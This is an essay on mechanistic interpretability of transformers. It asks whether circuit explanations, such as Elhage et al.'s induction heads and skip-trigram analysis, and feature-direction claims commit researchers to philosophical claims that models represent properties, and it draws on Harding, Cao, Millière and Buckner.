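# Circuit and feature explanations of transformers as claims about what a model represents

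## Transformers, circuits, features and the word "representation"

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers choose the design and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and people can't tell from looking at those numbers how the model arrives at an output. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by picking out parts of a trained model and stating what they do. They might say, for example, that one component copies a name, or that a direction in the model's internal space stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. The second statement, and perhaps the first, implies that something inside the model represents something outside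 it. Philosophers have argued for decades over what makes such a statement true of a brain, and some now ask the same about language models.

One of them is Jacqueline Harding (2023), who in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* offers an invented case. BERT, a transformer from 2018, has learned from a large body of text to fill in masked words and to predict whether one sentence follows another. A researcher attaches a small classifier to the end of it and trains the two together to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Now suppose the system gets this sentence wrong, and labels it ungrammatical:

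> John danced waltzes across the room.

One way to explain why the classifier chose "ungrammatical" is to trace the arithmetic. The classifier multiplied the last list of numbers it received from BERT by its own weights, and the score for "ungrammatical" came out higher. That list was a sum of earlier lists, each of which came from multiplying still earlier ones by matrices that anyone with a copy of the model can look up. Traced back to the input, this explanation is complete, but it has almost nothing to do with grammar.

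The other, shorter answer is that the model judges "waltzes" to be a verb, when it is a noun. That would explain the mistake, since the sentence already has the verb "danced" and has no place for a second. It also suggests testing the model on other words that can be either nouns or verbs. But it is not obvious what must be true of the numbers inside the model for this answer to be correct.

### The parts of a transformer

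Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A table called the embedding assigns each token a vector, which is a list of a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The model then keeps a running sum of vectors at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it.

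A layer has two components. If h stands for the vectors in the stream when they reach the layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the layer performs two additions, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in roughly this form:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn(h) is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, which run in parallel. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. For each position, it computes weights over the positions it can draw on, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second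 matrix to return to the original length. The entries in the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores then become probabilities for the next token. In the BERT example, the classifier replaces this step and outputs two probabilities instead of many thousands.

The layers only add to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. A researcher can therefore measure how much a given component contributed, and can also inspect the numbers at any layer and position. For one input, those numbers form an activation vector. Harding calls the part of the model that produces this vector the upstream system, and the part that computes the output from it the downstream system.

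### Circuits, features and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the explanation of one behaviour. The term came into use with work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Goh and colleagues (2020) looked for meaningful algorithms in the connections between these networks' neurons. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a made-up circuit for a transformer that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer then responds to the mixture of the two embeddings and raises the score of "Prize", and no other part of the model affects the completion. Real circuits are much messier, and researchers do not usually claim to have found the smallest set of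 parts that produces the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

The nodes of a circuit may be heads and MLPs, or they may be features. In one sense, a feature is an internal vector or unit in the model's activations that corresponds to a particular concept. Early researchers hoped that single neurons would serve as features, but many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers now more often look for directions, which are fixed vectors. The further an activation vector extends along a direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept and causally affect what the model does in connection with it. Many authors also use "feature" for the property itself, such as being a curve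 or having positive sentiment, so readers need to check which sense is meant.

To establish a causal difference, researchers use interventions, in which they change an internal state to see how the output changes. There are two main kinds.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest method is to set its activations to zero. But they may never be zero in normal operation, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that the resulting disruption can make the results noisy. Mean ablation instead replaces the activations with their average over many inputs.

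Patching replaces activations from one run of the model with activations from another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model continues with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If the score of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the overwritten activations had to do with the landmark or with what the model retrieves about it. Ablation could not have shown this, since deleting activations that only marked the text as English would also hurt the output. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would test for activations related to language instead, because the landmark stays the same.

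The direction of patching also matters. Putting activations from the normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into the normal run tests whether the original ones are necessary for it. In the Nobel circuit, restoring the attention head alone does not bring back "Prize" if the word "Peace" is still missing, although the head is necessary to the circuit.

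To apply this to "waltzes", suppose a researcher takes the activation vector at that word from "John composed waltzes in the room", where it is clearly a noun, and patches it into the sentence about dancing. If the label flips to "grammatical", the vector at "waltzes" plays a part in the error. But the patch replaced the whole vector, including everything it carries about the word and its surroundings, such as the word's number, its meaning and the verb before it. We would expect the flip if the model had represented the word as a verb, but also on several other hypotheses. To choose between them, we need to know what it would mean for the vector to represent the word as a verb.

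### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" is often just another word for an intermediate activation. On this thin usage, every internal state of a neural network is a representation, whatever it does. In *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain that the least demanding notion of representation requires only that a state carry information about something, meaning that it statistically depends on it. A person's heart rate then represents how excited the person is. Baker, Lange and colleagues do not regard the thin usage as a mistake, since it lets engineers compare internal encodings, and prefer some to others, without first settling what a representation really is.

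Harding uses "representation" in the other sense, as philosophers of cognitive science do. In this sense, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and helps explain what the system does because it stands for that thing. Claims about such representations support the counterfactual that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property. Harding also restricts these claims to parts of a system. The claim that an activation vector represents a word as a verb doesn't imply that BERT as a whole believes anything, so one can assess it without deciding whether BERT has a mind.

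Philosophers divide a representation into vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, for instance an activation vector, and it is the only part that enters into the model's arithmetic. The content is what the vehicle represents, for instance that "waltzes" is a verb.

The thin sense of "representation" doesn't help explain BERT's error. The activation vector at "waltzes" depends statistically on the input, as it does for every other sentence, and this dependence alone doesn't make the vector right or wrong about anything. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. Someone wearing them reaches to the left for an object on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet their internal states carry as much information about the object's location as anyone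 else's. We can call a state mistaken only if we have a notion of what it is supposed to stand for, and correlation does not provide one.

Researchers can easily start with the thin sense of "representation" and finish with the stronger one. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, find this shift in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh's group measured whether pairs of inputs that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in another's, and found that the agreement grows as models get larger and better. They proposed that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. The measurement requires only the thin sense, but the conclusion is about what the activations stand for, which similarity between two sets of activations does not settle. Landau and Keren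 accept the move to the stronger sense, provided researchers then say what determines the content.

### Explanations that presuppose representation

Harding's main observation is that explanations of neural models that people can understand "often presuppose a notion of a model representing a property". The "waltzes" explanation is one example. In another, also invented, GPT-3 is given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell. Who was unwell?" and answers "the patient". With "he" in place of "she", it answers "the doctor". A natural hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. Engineers who try to remove gender bias from a model's internal states rely on the same sort of claim, whether or not they put it that way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that explaining a model's behaviour by its features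 means explaining it by its representations. They suspect that even the loose usage of "representation" in machine learning relies on the stronger one, since people presumably call activations "representations" because they assume that the activations encode something the model can use.

The observation is qualified by "often", and the arithmetical answer about BERT shows that a correct account of a model's output need not mention representation. Harding reads the other explanations as appealing to representation because the tasks are complex linguistic ones, for which no comparably clear explanation without representation exists. Some other systems do have such an explanation. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor on a steam engine, whose spinning arms rise and close a valve as the engine speeds up, regulates speed without representing it. If somebody found an equally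 clear account of how BERT sorts sentences that didn't mention nouns and verbs, Harding's reason would no longer apply to that case, but nobody has one at present. A different reply is that "judges to be a verb" is only a convenient way of talking, and Rosa Cao's work bears on whether such claims are literally true.

The observation requires only that the explanations can be true or false. Harding says they need not even be plausible, and that a real account of such an error would be far more complicated. Even someone who wants to refute the claim that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb has to know what would make it true, and ideally how to test for it. Harding's argument also does not assume that models represent linguistic properties, though she finds it compelling that current ones do.

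### If all such explanations were false

Representational explanations may aim to state facts about what models represent when there are no such facts. Harding calls this possibility an error theory about these explanations. To say what would be left if that were so, she turns to the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can study a system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models.

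- The computational level concerns which problem the system solves, and what an ideal solution would be.
- The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures by which the system reaches or approximates a solution.
- The implementation level concerns how something physical, such as brain tissue or the weights and units of a network, realises those representations and procedures.

If the error theory is right, models can be explained at the computational and implementation levels but not at the algorithmic level. An implementation-level explanation could draw on all of the model's arithmetic. An example at the computational level is one that Ku and colleagues report for GPT-4. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. The model was trained to predict the next token, and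 "30" is presumably more common than "29" in written text. This explains the surprising pattern of errors, and would have let one predict it, without any claim about what the model's internal states represent.

The "waltzes" explanation and the one about the doctor would no longer be available. One could try to keep an algorithmic level by calling the vectors the representations and the run from input to output the algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as the only option for a trained network without some interpretation, but a trivial one, since it restates the arithmetic in other words.

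The consequences for circuits are less clear. Ku and colleagues list circuits, patching and sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activation vectors down into features) among the tools for the implementation level. If circuit explanations belong at that level, the error theory does not apply to them. A statement that a certain head adds a certain vector at a certain position belongs there. "This head copies the name" is harder to place, because it depends on whether "the name" refers to a vector or to what the vector stands for.

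## What the circuit explanations of Elhage et al. (2021) attribute to a model

Harding lists Elhage and colleagues among the researchers whose explanations presuppose that models represent properties. Their paper is a good test case because most of it is algebra. Where they describe attention heads as copying tokens or passing information to each other, they also write out the corresponding matrices. We can therefore ask whether each statement ascribes content to part of the model or only describes what the matrices do.

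The algebra stays manageable because the models are tiny. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and removed the MLPs, leaving only attention heads. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and MLPs make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The group had made little headway with MLPs and called this a major weakness. They also ignored biases, which are constants that a layer adds whatever its input, and the rescaling step, most of which they could fold into neighbouring matrices. They considered these simplifications minor.

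### Multiplying out the matrices

The simplest case is a model with no layers at all, only the embedding and the unembedding, written as the matrices W_E and W_U:

T = W_U W_E

This model cannot take earlier tokens into account. At best, it can score each token by the logarithm of how often that token follows the current one in the training text. The product W_U W_E therefore approximates a table of statistics for bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens. For instance, one entry gives "Obama" a high score after "Barack".

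Now add a layer of attention heads. The residual stream is a sum, so each head can be treated separately. Let x_j be the vector in the stream at position j, and let A_ij be the attention weight that position i gives to position j. A head computes its output in three steps:

1. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix W_V, which gives a value vector v_j = W_V x_j.
2. For each position i, it adds up the value vectors in proportion to the attention weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
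3. It multiplies the result by a matrix W_O and adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i.

Elhage and colleagues combine the three steps into one expression:

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

Here x is the whole array of vectors, one for each position. The tensor product ⊗ means that the two matrices act on different sides of this array. A mixes vectors across positions, while W_O W_V, usually written W_OV, applies the same transformation to the vector at every position. Which positions a head reads from is therefore separate from how it transforms the vectors there.

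The head computes its attention weights using two further matrices, W_Q and W_K. It multiplies the vector at position i by W_Q to get a query and the vector at position j by W_K to get a key. The dot product of the query and key is the attention score for that pair of positions. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, so the weights at each position add up to one. If W_QK stands for W_Qᵀ W_K, then A = softmax(xᵀ W_QK x).

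The next step, path expansion, is just multiplying out brackets. In a one-layer model the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads, and the unembedding acts on that sum. Written term by term, the model is

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

Each term follows one path from the input tokens to the output scores. The direct path, W_U W_E, skips the heads and is the same as the zero-layer model. Its identity factor, Id, means that it moves nothing between positions. Every other term follows a path through a single head, which is what "circuit" means here, and two matrices describe what that head does. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives how much attending to each token changes the score of each possible next token. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score between each current token and each earlier one.

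Both matrices have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so one can read them without knowing anything about the vectors in between. But with about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues write that they have turned the one-layer model into a compressed Chinese room and are left with "a giant pile of cards". The Chinese room is John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules he doesn't understand.

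### A one-layer model and its mistakes

A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, a gap of any length, the current token and the next one, as in "keep … in mind". Suppose an attention head's OV circuit has an entry of 4 from "keep" to "mind" and 3 from "keep" to "bay". Suppose also that its QK circuit leads the head to give "keep" an attention weight of 0.75 when the current token is "in" and 0.5 when it is "at". The remaining weight goes to a start-of-text token that adds nothing to the score of "mind" or "bay". The head's contribution to each score is the attention weight on "keep" times the OV entry.

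| Text so far | Weight on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.75 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| keep … at | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The head has learned both idioms, since it raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". But it also raises "bay" after "keep … in". An extra 2.25 on the score multiplies the odds of "bay" against an unaffected token by more than nine. Changing the numbers would not fix this, because the attention weight depends on the earlier token and the current one, while the OV entry depends on the earlier token and the next one. The table therefore always has the form f(a,b,c) = f₁(a,b) f₂(a,c), and nothing in it depends on whether the current token goes with the next. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same idioms and report that such errors are very common in their trained models. They call the errors bugs,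 but suspect that the tradeoff is good for the model overall. Other heads or the direct path may mask some of the effect.

The table is an incomplete description of the head. Attention weights add up to one, so a token that attracts attention reduces the weight on the others. In the example, "keep" gets three times the weight of the start token after "in". If the text also contains a token that attracts four times as much attention as "keep", the weight on "keep" drops from 0.75 to about 0.19, and "mind" gains 0.75 instead of 3. Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the earlier tokens, but their summary, that one-layer models are an ensemble of bigram and skip-trigram models, leaves this out. The path expansion is exact, but the skip-trigram reading is exact only if one holds the attention weights fixed at their values in a particular run.

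Most heads in the one-layer model use much of their capacity for copying, which means that when they attend to a token, they raise the score of that token. Some heads do a slightly odd version of this with words that can be tokenized in two ways. For example, "Ralph" is a single token when a space comes before it, but otherwise splits into "R" and "alph". These heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and then raise the score of "alph".

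Elhage and colleagues detect copying from the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, which avoids reading its billions of entries. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. For an OV circuit, v is a weighted combination of tokens. A positive λ means that attending to this combination, which might consist of plural words, raises the scores of the same combination. A copying head should have mostly positive eigenvalues, rather than the roughly even split between positive and negative expected of a random matrix. By this test, 10 of the model's 12 heads copy.

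A matrix can pass the eigenvalue test without copying every token. The matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1), for example, has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own score. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases but take positive eigenvalues as strong evidence that a head copies on average. They are also unsure how to define copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that "copy" some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than a single token.

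### How an induction head works

In a two-layer model, second-layer heads can use what first-layer heads have added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and they distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition by whether the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries, keys or values. Q- and K-composition affect where the later head attends, while V-composition affects what it moves.

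In small two-layer models, composition mostly builds induction heads. When a token recurs, these heads raise the score of the token that followed it earlier, so after A B C A they raise the score of B.

A head in the first layer attends from every position to the one before. It can do this whatever the tokens are, because in these models information about position enters the queries and keys directly. At B's position, this previous-token head adds a transformed copy of A's embedding, so the stream there holds

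W_E b + W_OV¹ W_E a

where a and b stand for the two tokens and the superscript marks the first-layer head. At C's position the stream likewise holds something from C and something from B.

The induction head is in the second layer. At the final A, it computes an attention score for every position so far. Each score is a sum of terms, and the one that matters here is

(W_E c)ᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E p

where c is the current token and p is the token before the position to which the head might attend. Suppose that training has set the matrices so that this term is 4 when c and p are the same token and 0 when they differ, and ignore the other terms. The current token is A, and only B's position has an A before it, so B's position scores 4 and the other four positions score 0. After the softmax, B's position has a weight of about 0.93. The induction head's OV circuit copies, so the score of B goes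 up.

The head would complete the pair in the same way whatever tokens A and B were, even if they never occurred together in the training text. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues compare the two-layer model to a program running an algorithm and the one-layer model to look-up tables.

A one-layer model can't easily do the same. Before any head has acted, the vector at B's position depends only on B, so it contains nothing that a query from the second A could match. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) turns this into a proof. In the proof, Alice has a string of k bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They build a text with a marker before each bit. The marker before the bit Bob wants is a question mark, and the text ends with another question mark, so a model that solves the induction task must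 output the bit Bob wants.

In a one-layer model, however, the attention output at the last position is a weighted average over the text, which splits into a part that depends on Alice's bits and a part that depends on Bob's markers. Alice could send Bob her part as a few numbers for each head, and he could finish the computation himself. But for Bob to be able to recover any bit he chooses, she has to send at least k bits in total, so the product of the number of heads, the length of their vectors and the number of bits per number must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the length of the vectors can stay constant, and the bits per number need to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

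### Evidence for the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues inferred the mechanism from one trained two-layer model and then checked it in several ways. They measured composition by the size of the product of the matrices involved, relative to the sizes of the separate matrices. They found significant K-composition between some second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. They later corrected this result because of a bug in their software. The previous-token head was still as important, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

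In the hardest test, Elhage et al. (2021) ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which tokens usually follow others doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier repetition.

Elhage et al. (2021) applied the eigenvalue test to every head's OV circuit, to check for copying, and to its K-composition term, to check for matching. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both. They ask whether this is circular, since they had picked out these heads by their large K-composition. They answer that large K-composition does not require positive eigenvalues, and that the selection did not require the OV circuits to copy.

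Later work has supported the mechanism and clarified its limits. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, conceded that the first paper had been vague about what an induction head is, and defined it by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's score. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 head ablations to find out how far induction heads explain why models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models.

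In larger models, induction heads do not work alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports heads with high induction scores in all eight of the small open models it examined. Removing the strongest one clearly damaged copying from context in three models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much harm as removing the head. However, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) suggests that the heads matter because of the pattern they follow. Blocking only the induction pattern in some of these heads reduced performance about as much as removing the heads altogether.

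All this is good evidence that such heads exist in trained models and do what the algebra predicts, but it doesn't show whether the vector at B's position represents anything. To answer that, we have to look at how Elhage and colleagues describe the mechanism.

### Which statements ascribe content

Their statements fall into three groups, which differ in what it would take to refute them.

| Group | Example | What would refute it |
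|---|---|---|
| Mathematical equivalences | A head's output is (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x | A mistake in the algebra |
| Claims about token statistics | W_U W_E gives "Obama" a high score after "Barack" because the two often occur together | A different entry in the matrix, or different frequencies in the text |
| Claims about information | A first-layer head moves information about A to B's position, and an induction head uses it | An experiment in which the vector at B's position makes no such difference |

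The mathematical equivalences in Elhage et al. (2021) do not imply that a model represents anything. They hold for an untrained network with random weights as well as for a trained one, and nobody would say that the random network represents grammar or names. One equivalence also gives a reason not to assign content to particular activation values. Because the layers only add to the residual stream and apply matrices to it, one can rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get exactly the same outputs from different activation vectors.

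The claims about token statistics are less clear-cut. Elhage and colleagues write that W_U W_E helps "represent bigram statistics". The matrix may represent facts about the training text, as a frequency dictionary does, but it can't stand for a property of the particular text the model is processing, because it is part of the model's weights and is the same for every input. Harding's claims are about activation vectors, which vary with the input. We could also drop the word "represent" from the sentence about "Barack" and say, without losing anything, that the entries of the matrix approximate the logarithms of the frequencies.

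The claims about information come closest to ascribing content. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between layers. Attention heads work with much shorter vectors than the stream, often 64 or 128 numbers long, so different heads can use different subspaces without interfering. Information written into a subspace stays there unless another layer deletes it. Some heads and neurons appear to delete information by reading it in and writing out its negative, which Elhage and colleagues compare to memory management. The stream has many fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it, and researchers explain how it can still carry their information by superposition, the packing of more features into a vector than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues write of the induction mechanism that "it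 knows how the token was previously used".

Other researchers have kept this vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, says that the previous-token head "writes information about the preceding token into the residual stream" and that the induction head uses this information in its key. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) says that the first layer of a similar circuit produces a "residual-stream representation of the current and previous states", though it could be using "representation" in the thin sense. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, go further and state the content. They say that the previous-token head stores the information "the token before me is [A]" in a dedicated subspace at B's position.

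### The argument that circuit explanations are representational

Harding cites Elhage and colleagues in a list, without discussing a particular circuit. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also cites them, and takes circuit analyses to describe computational pathways between features that the model represents. One way to spell out the argument behind such readings is this:

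1. A circuit explanation accounts for a model's output by saying that one component leaves information in an internal state and that a later component uses it.
2. The explanation identifies this information by what it is about, such as which token came before B, and not by the numbers in the state.
3. The later component has the effect it has because the state carries that information. If the state had carried different information, the output would have changed to match.
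4. An internal state that stands for something, and helps explain what a system does because it stands for that thing, is a representation in Harding's sense.
5. So circuit explanations claim that models have representations.

The argument fails at the start when applied to the skip-trigram table. The explanation of why a one-layer model makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" uses an attention weight and an entry in the OV circuit, both of which relate tokens to tokens. The model has vectors in between, but multiplying the matrices together removes them from the explanation, leaving no state that could carry information from one component to another.

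The error with "bay" supports the same conclusion. The prediction is wrong because "keep … in bay" is not an English phrase, but this doesn't imply that any internal state was false of the input. The text did contain "keep", the current token was "in", and the head attended accordingly, so only the prediction was wrong. In Harding's example, by contrast, BERT is supposed to have got the sentence wrong because it had first represented "waltzes" as a verb. So we can explain a model's systematic errors in detail without saying that it misrepresents anything.

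The induction head fits the argument much better. Its explanation includes an intermediate state, the vector that the previous-token head adds at B's position, and we identify that vector by the token it came from. The output also depends on this vector in the way the argument requires. If a researcher replaced A's contribution at B's position with that of another token, D, then by the algebra above the induction head should attend to B after a D and no longer after a second A, as if the text had contained D B.

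Researchers have since run experiments of this kind on more complicated circuits. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) says that a language model keeps track of characters, objects and their states by holding an "address", a "pointer" and a "payload" in its residual stream. The researchers tested this by exchanging vectors between runs and comparing the model's answers with those the hypothesis predicted.

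Millière and Buckner add that the subspace in which the previous-token head stores its result works much like a variable in a computer program. One component stores a value there, and a different component looks it up later. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, they call such computations non-content-specific, meaning that the procedure is the same whatever content it operates on. The result still depends on the content, since the head that looks up the value attends to B only if that value matches the current token.

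The argument still has a gap between its third step, that a state carries information and affects the output, and its fourth, that the state stands for something. Heart rate carries information about excitement, but on most views it doesn't stand for excitement. Yetman quotes William Ramsey's complaint that people now count practically any causal intermediary between a network's input and output as a representation, which leaves the word with almost no meaning. The previous-token vector is more than just a causal intermediary, because the induction head compares it specifically with the current token. Whether that is enough depends on one's conditions for representation, which aren't part of the algebra.

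The algebra also doesn't determine what the content would be, because the same matrices fit two readings of the vector at B's position. Millière and Buckner read it as a statement about the text, that A came before. One could equally read it as an instruction to attend to B's position if the current token is A. Millière and Buckner themselves describe the induction head's output as an instruction, "predict that the next token will be [B]".

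### Information as shorthand for linear maps

A sceptic can reply that "reading", "writing" and "information" are abbreviations. Elhage and colleagues put the verbs in quotation marks when they introduce them. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is also cautious, saying only that components "can be viewed as reading from and writing to a common vector space".

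"Information" can be paraphrased too. Elhage and colleagues measure how much information a second-layer head reads in from a first-layer head by the relative size of a matrix product. Sanford and colleagues count the bits that a one-layer model would need, and their proof works whatever those bits stand for. Yetman, who defends representational explanations, agrees that information "is not a substance" and has no causal role apart from the state that carries it.

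On this view, the whole explanation of the induction head is roughly as follows. At each position, a first-layer head adds a fixed linear function of the previous token's embedding. A second-layer head's attention score for an earlier position includes a term that is large when the vector added there came from the same token as the current one. The second-layer head then adds a vector that raises the logit of the token it attends to. This paraphrase doesn't refer to information or content, but someone could use it to make all the same predictions as the original explanation.

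A similar-sounding claim is that a language model only multiplies matrices. Millière and Buckner call this the Re-description Fallacy, because describing a network as one mathematical function doesn't identify the mechanisms that produce its behaviour. Their objection is fair against someone who offers the arithmetic of the whole model as an explanation, but weak against the paraphrase of the induction head, which picks out the same components as the original and describes the same causal steps.

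A better reply starts from the fact that one can rotate the residual stream without changing the outputs. Two separately trained models will also use different vectors. An explanation that covers all induction heads therefore has to identify the vector at B's position by its relation to the previous token, not by its numbers. The second step of the argument does this, and so does the paraphrase, which describes the vector as a function of the previous token's embedding. But a vector can be a function of a token without standing for it, so the sceptic can accept the point about rotation without accepting that the vector stands for the previous token.

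The two descriptions differ in whether they allow for error. Suppose that on some input the previous-token head attended to the token two places back. If its vector represents which token came immediately before, the vector is wrong on this input. The paraphrase can describe what happened and what the output will be, but it gives no reason to call the vector wrong. In the model that Elhage et al. (2021) analysed, the previous-token head did give some weight to the current token and to the token two back, and their correction showed that two induction heads also used a head that attends to several recent tokens. The mechanism could be tracking the previous token imprecisely, or it could be working properly and tracking something broader. The weights are consistent with both possibilities, so we would need an account of what the vector is for to choose between them.

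The induction head in a two-layer model can be explained in three sentences without treating it as representational, and the explanation is comparably clear. Harding's reason for reading explanations as representational was that no such alternative exists. Her reason therefore doesn't support a representational reading of this circuit, which is the one Elhage and colleagues understood best, although it may still apply to her own examples about "waltzes" and the doctor.

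It may also apply to induction heads in larger models. Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads also complete patterns in which the earlier tokens are only similar to the current ones, not identical. The paraphrase then has to state which tokens count as similar. A list of the pairs might run to millions of entries, and a researcher would rather say that the head matches words with the same meaning or grammatical role. That explanation mentions properties of words, as Harding's examples do, so the sceptic has to argue that even this is only a convenient summary of the list.

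## Cao (2022) on use, and whether representational claims are literally true

A sceptic who thinks "this head matches words with the same meaning" is only a convenient summary still has to say what more such a claim could be. Rosa Cao, a neuroscientist turned philosopher, addresses this problem for the brain in *Putting representations to use* (2022), which Harding cites alongside Elhage and colleagues. For Cao, whether the brain contains representations depends on what we mean by "representation" and what we want representations to do for us.

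One of Harding's examples of a property is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model's residual stream that tracks this property. At the last word before the verb, activation vectors have a component along the direction of about 3 if the subject is plural and about −3 if it is singular. After "The keys to the cabinet", the component is 3 and the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". When the researcher changes the component to −3 and leaves the rest of the vector alone, "is" becomes more probable than "are". The researcher concludes that the direction represents grammatical number. We can compare the positions by asking whether that conclusion is literally true or a convenient way of describing some arithmetic.

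### Effects that make sense given the content

Yetman quotes Cao as saying that if you change a representation upstream, you should expect behaviour to change downstream "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". So not just any effect will do. If reversing the component turned "are" into "is", and a later "they" into "it", and did little else, the result would make sense if the model now treated the subject as singular. If reversing it made the model switch to French, the direction would still have a causal role, but "grammatical number" would not help anyone understand that role. Yetman imagines someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk. The map affects what this person does, but the streets drawn on it have nothing to do with the effect.

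Cao made a related point in a podcast discussion, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (Middlebrooks, 2025). The neurologist John Krakauer had objected that causal evidence explains little. He said he knows exactly which lesions will make a patient lose language, but learns hardly anything from this about how the brain computes it. Cao replied that such lesions help to explain strokes, and that to explain language one would look for manipulations that change specific, fine-grained aspects of it. Ablating a whole layer of a language model resembles the stroke, while reversing one component is closer to the manipulations Cao wants.

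But the demand doesn't always single out one content. Suppose the model wrongly continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and the component there is 2. That value is wrong if the direction stands for the number of the subject, but right if it stands for the number of the nearest noun, in which case the error is in the later layers' use of it to choose the verb. Changing the component to −3 would produce "is", which is intelligible on either reading. To tell the readings apart, the researcher has to vary the number of the subject and the number of the nearest noun separately and see which one the component follows. It may follow the subject in most sentences and the nearest noun in some. Then the direction could stand for the subject's number imperfectly, or for some mixture of the two quite accurately.

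### Harding and representational pragmatism

Harding takes the name "representational pragmatism" from Cao. On this view, a state is a representation if we can identify it, identify it again on other occasions, and manipulate it so that it does what we think a representation should do in that context. A probe has to pick out the state, which then counts as a candidate relative to that probe. Intervening on the state must also produce the effects we would expect from its supposed role. This requirement prevents researchers from grouping unrelated activity together and calling it a representation.

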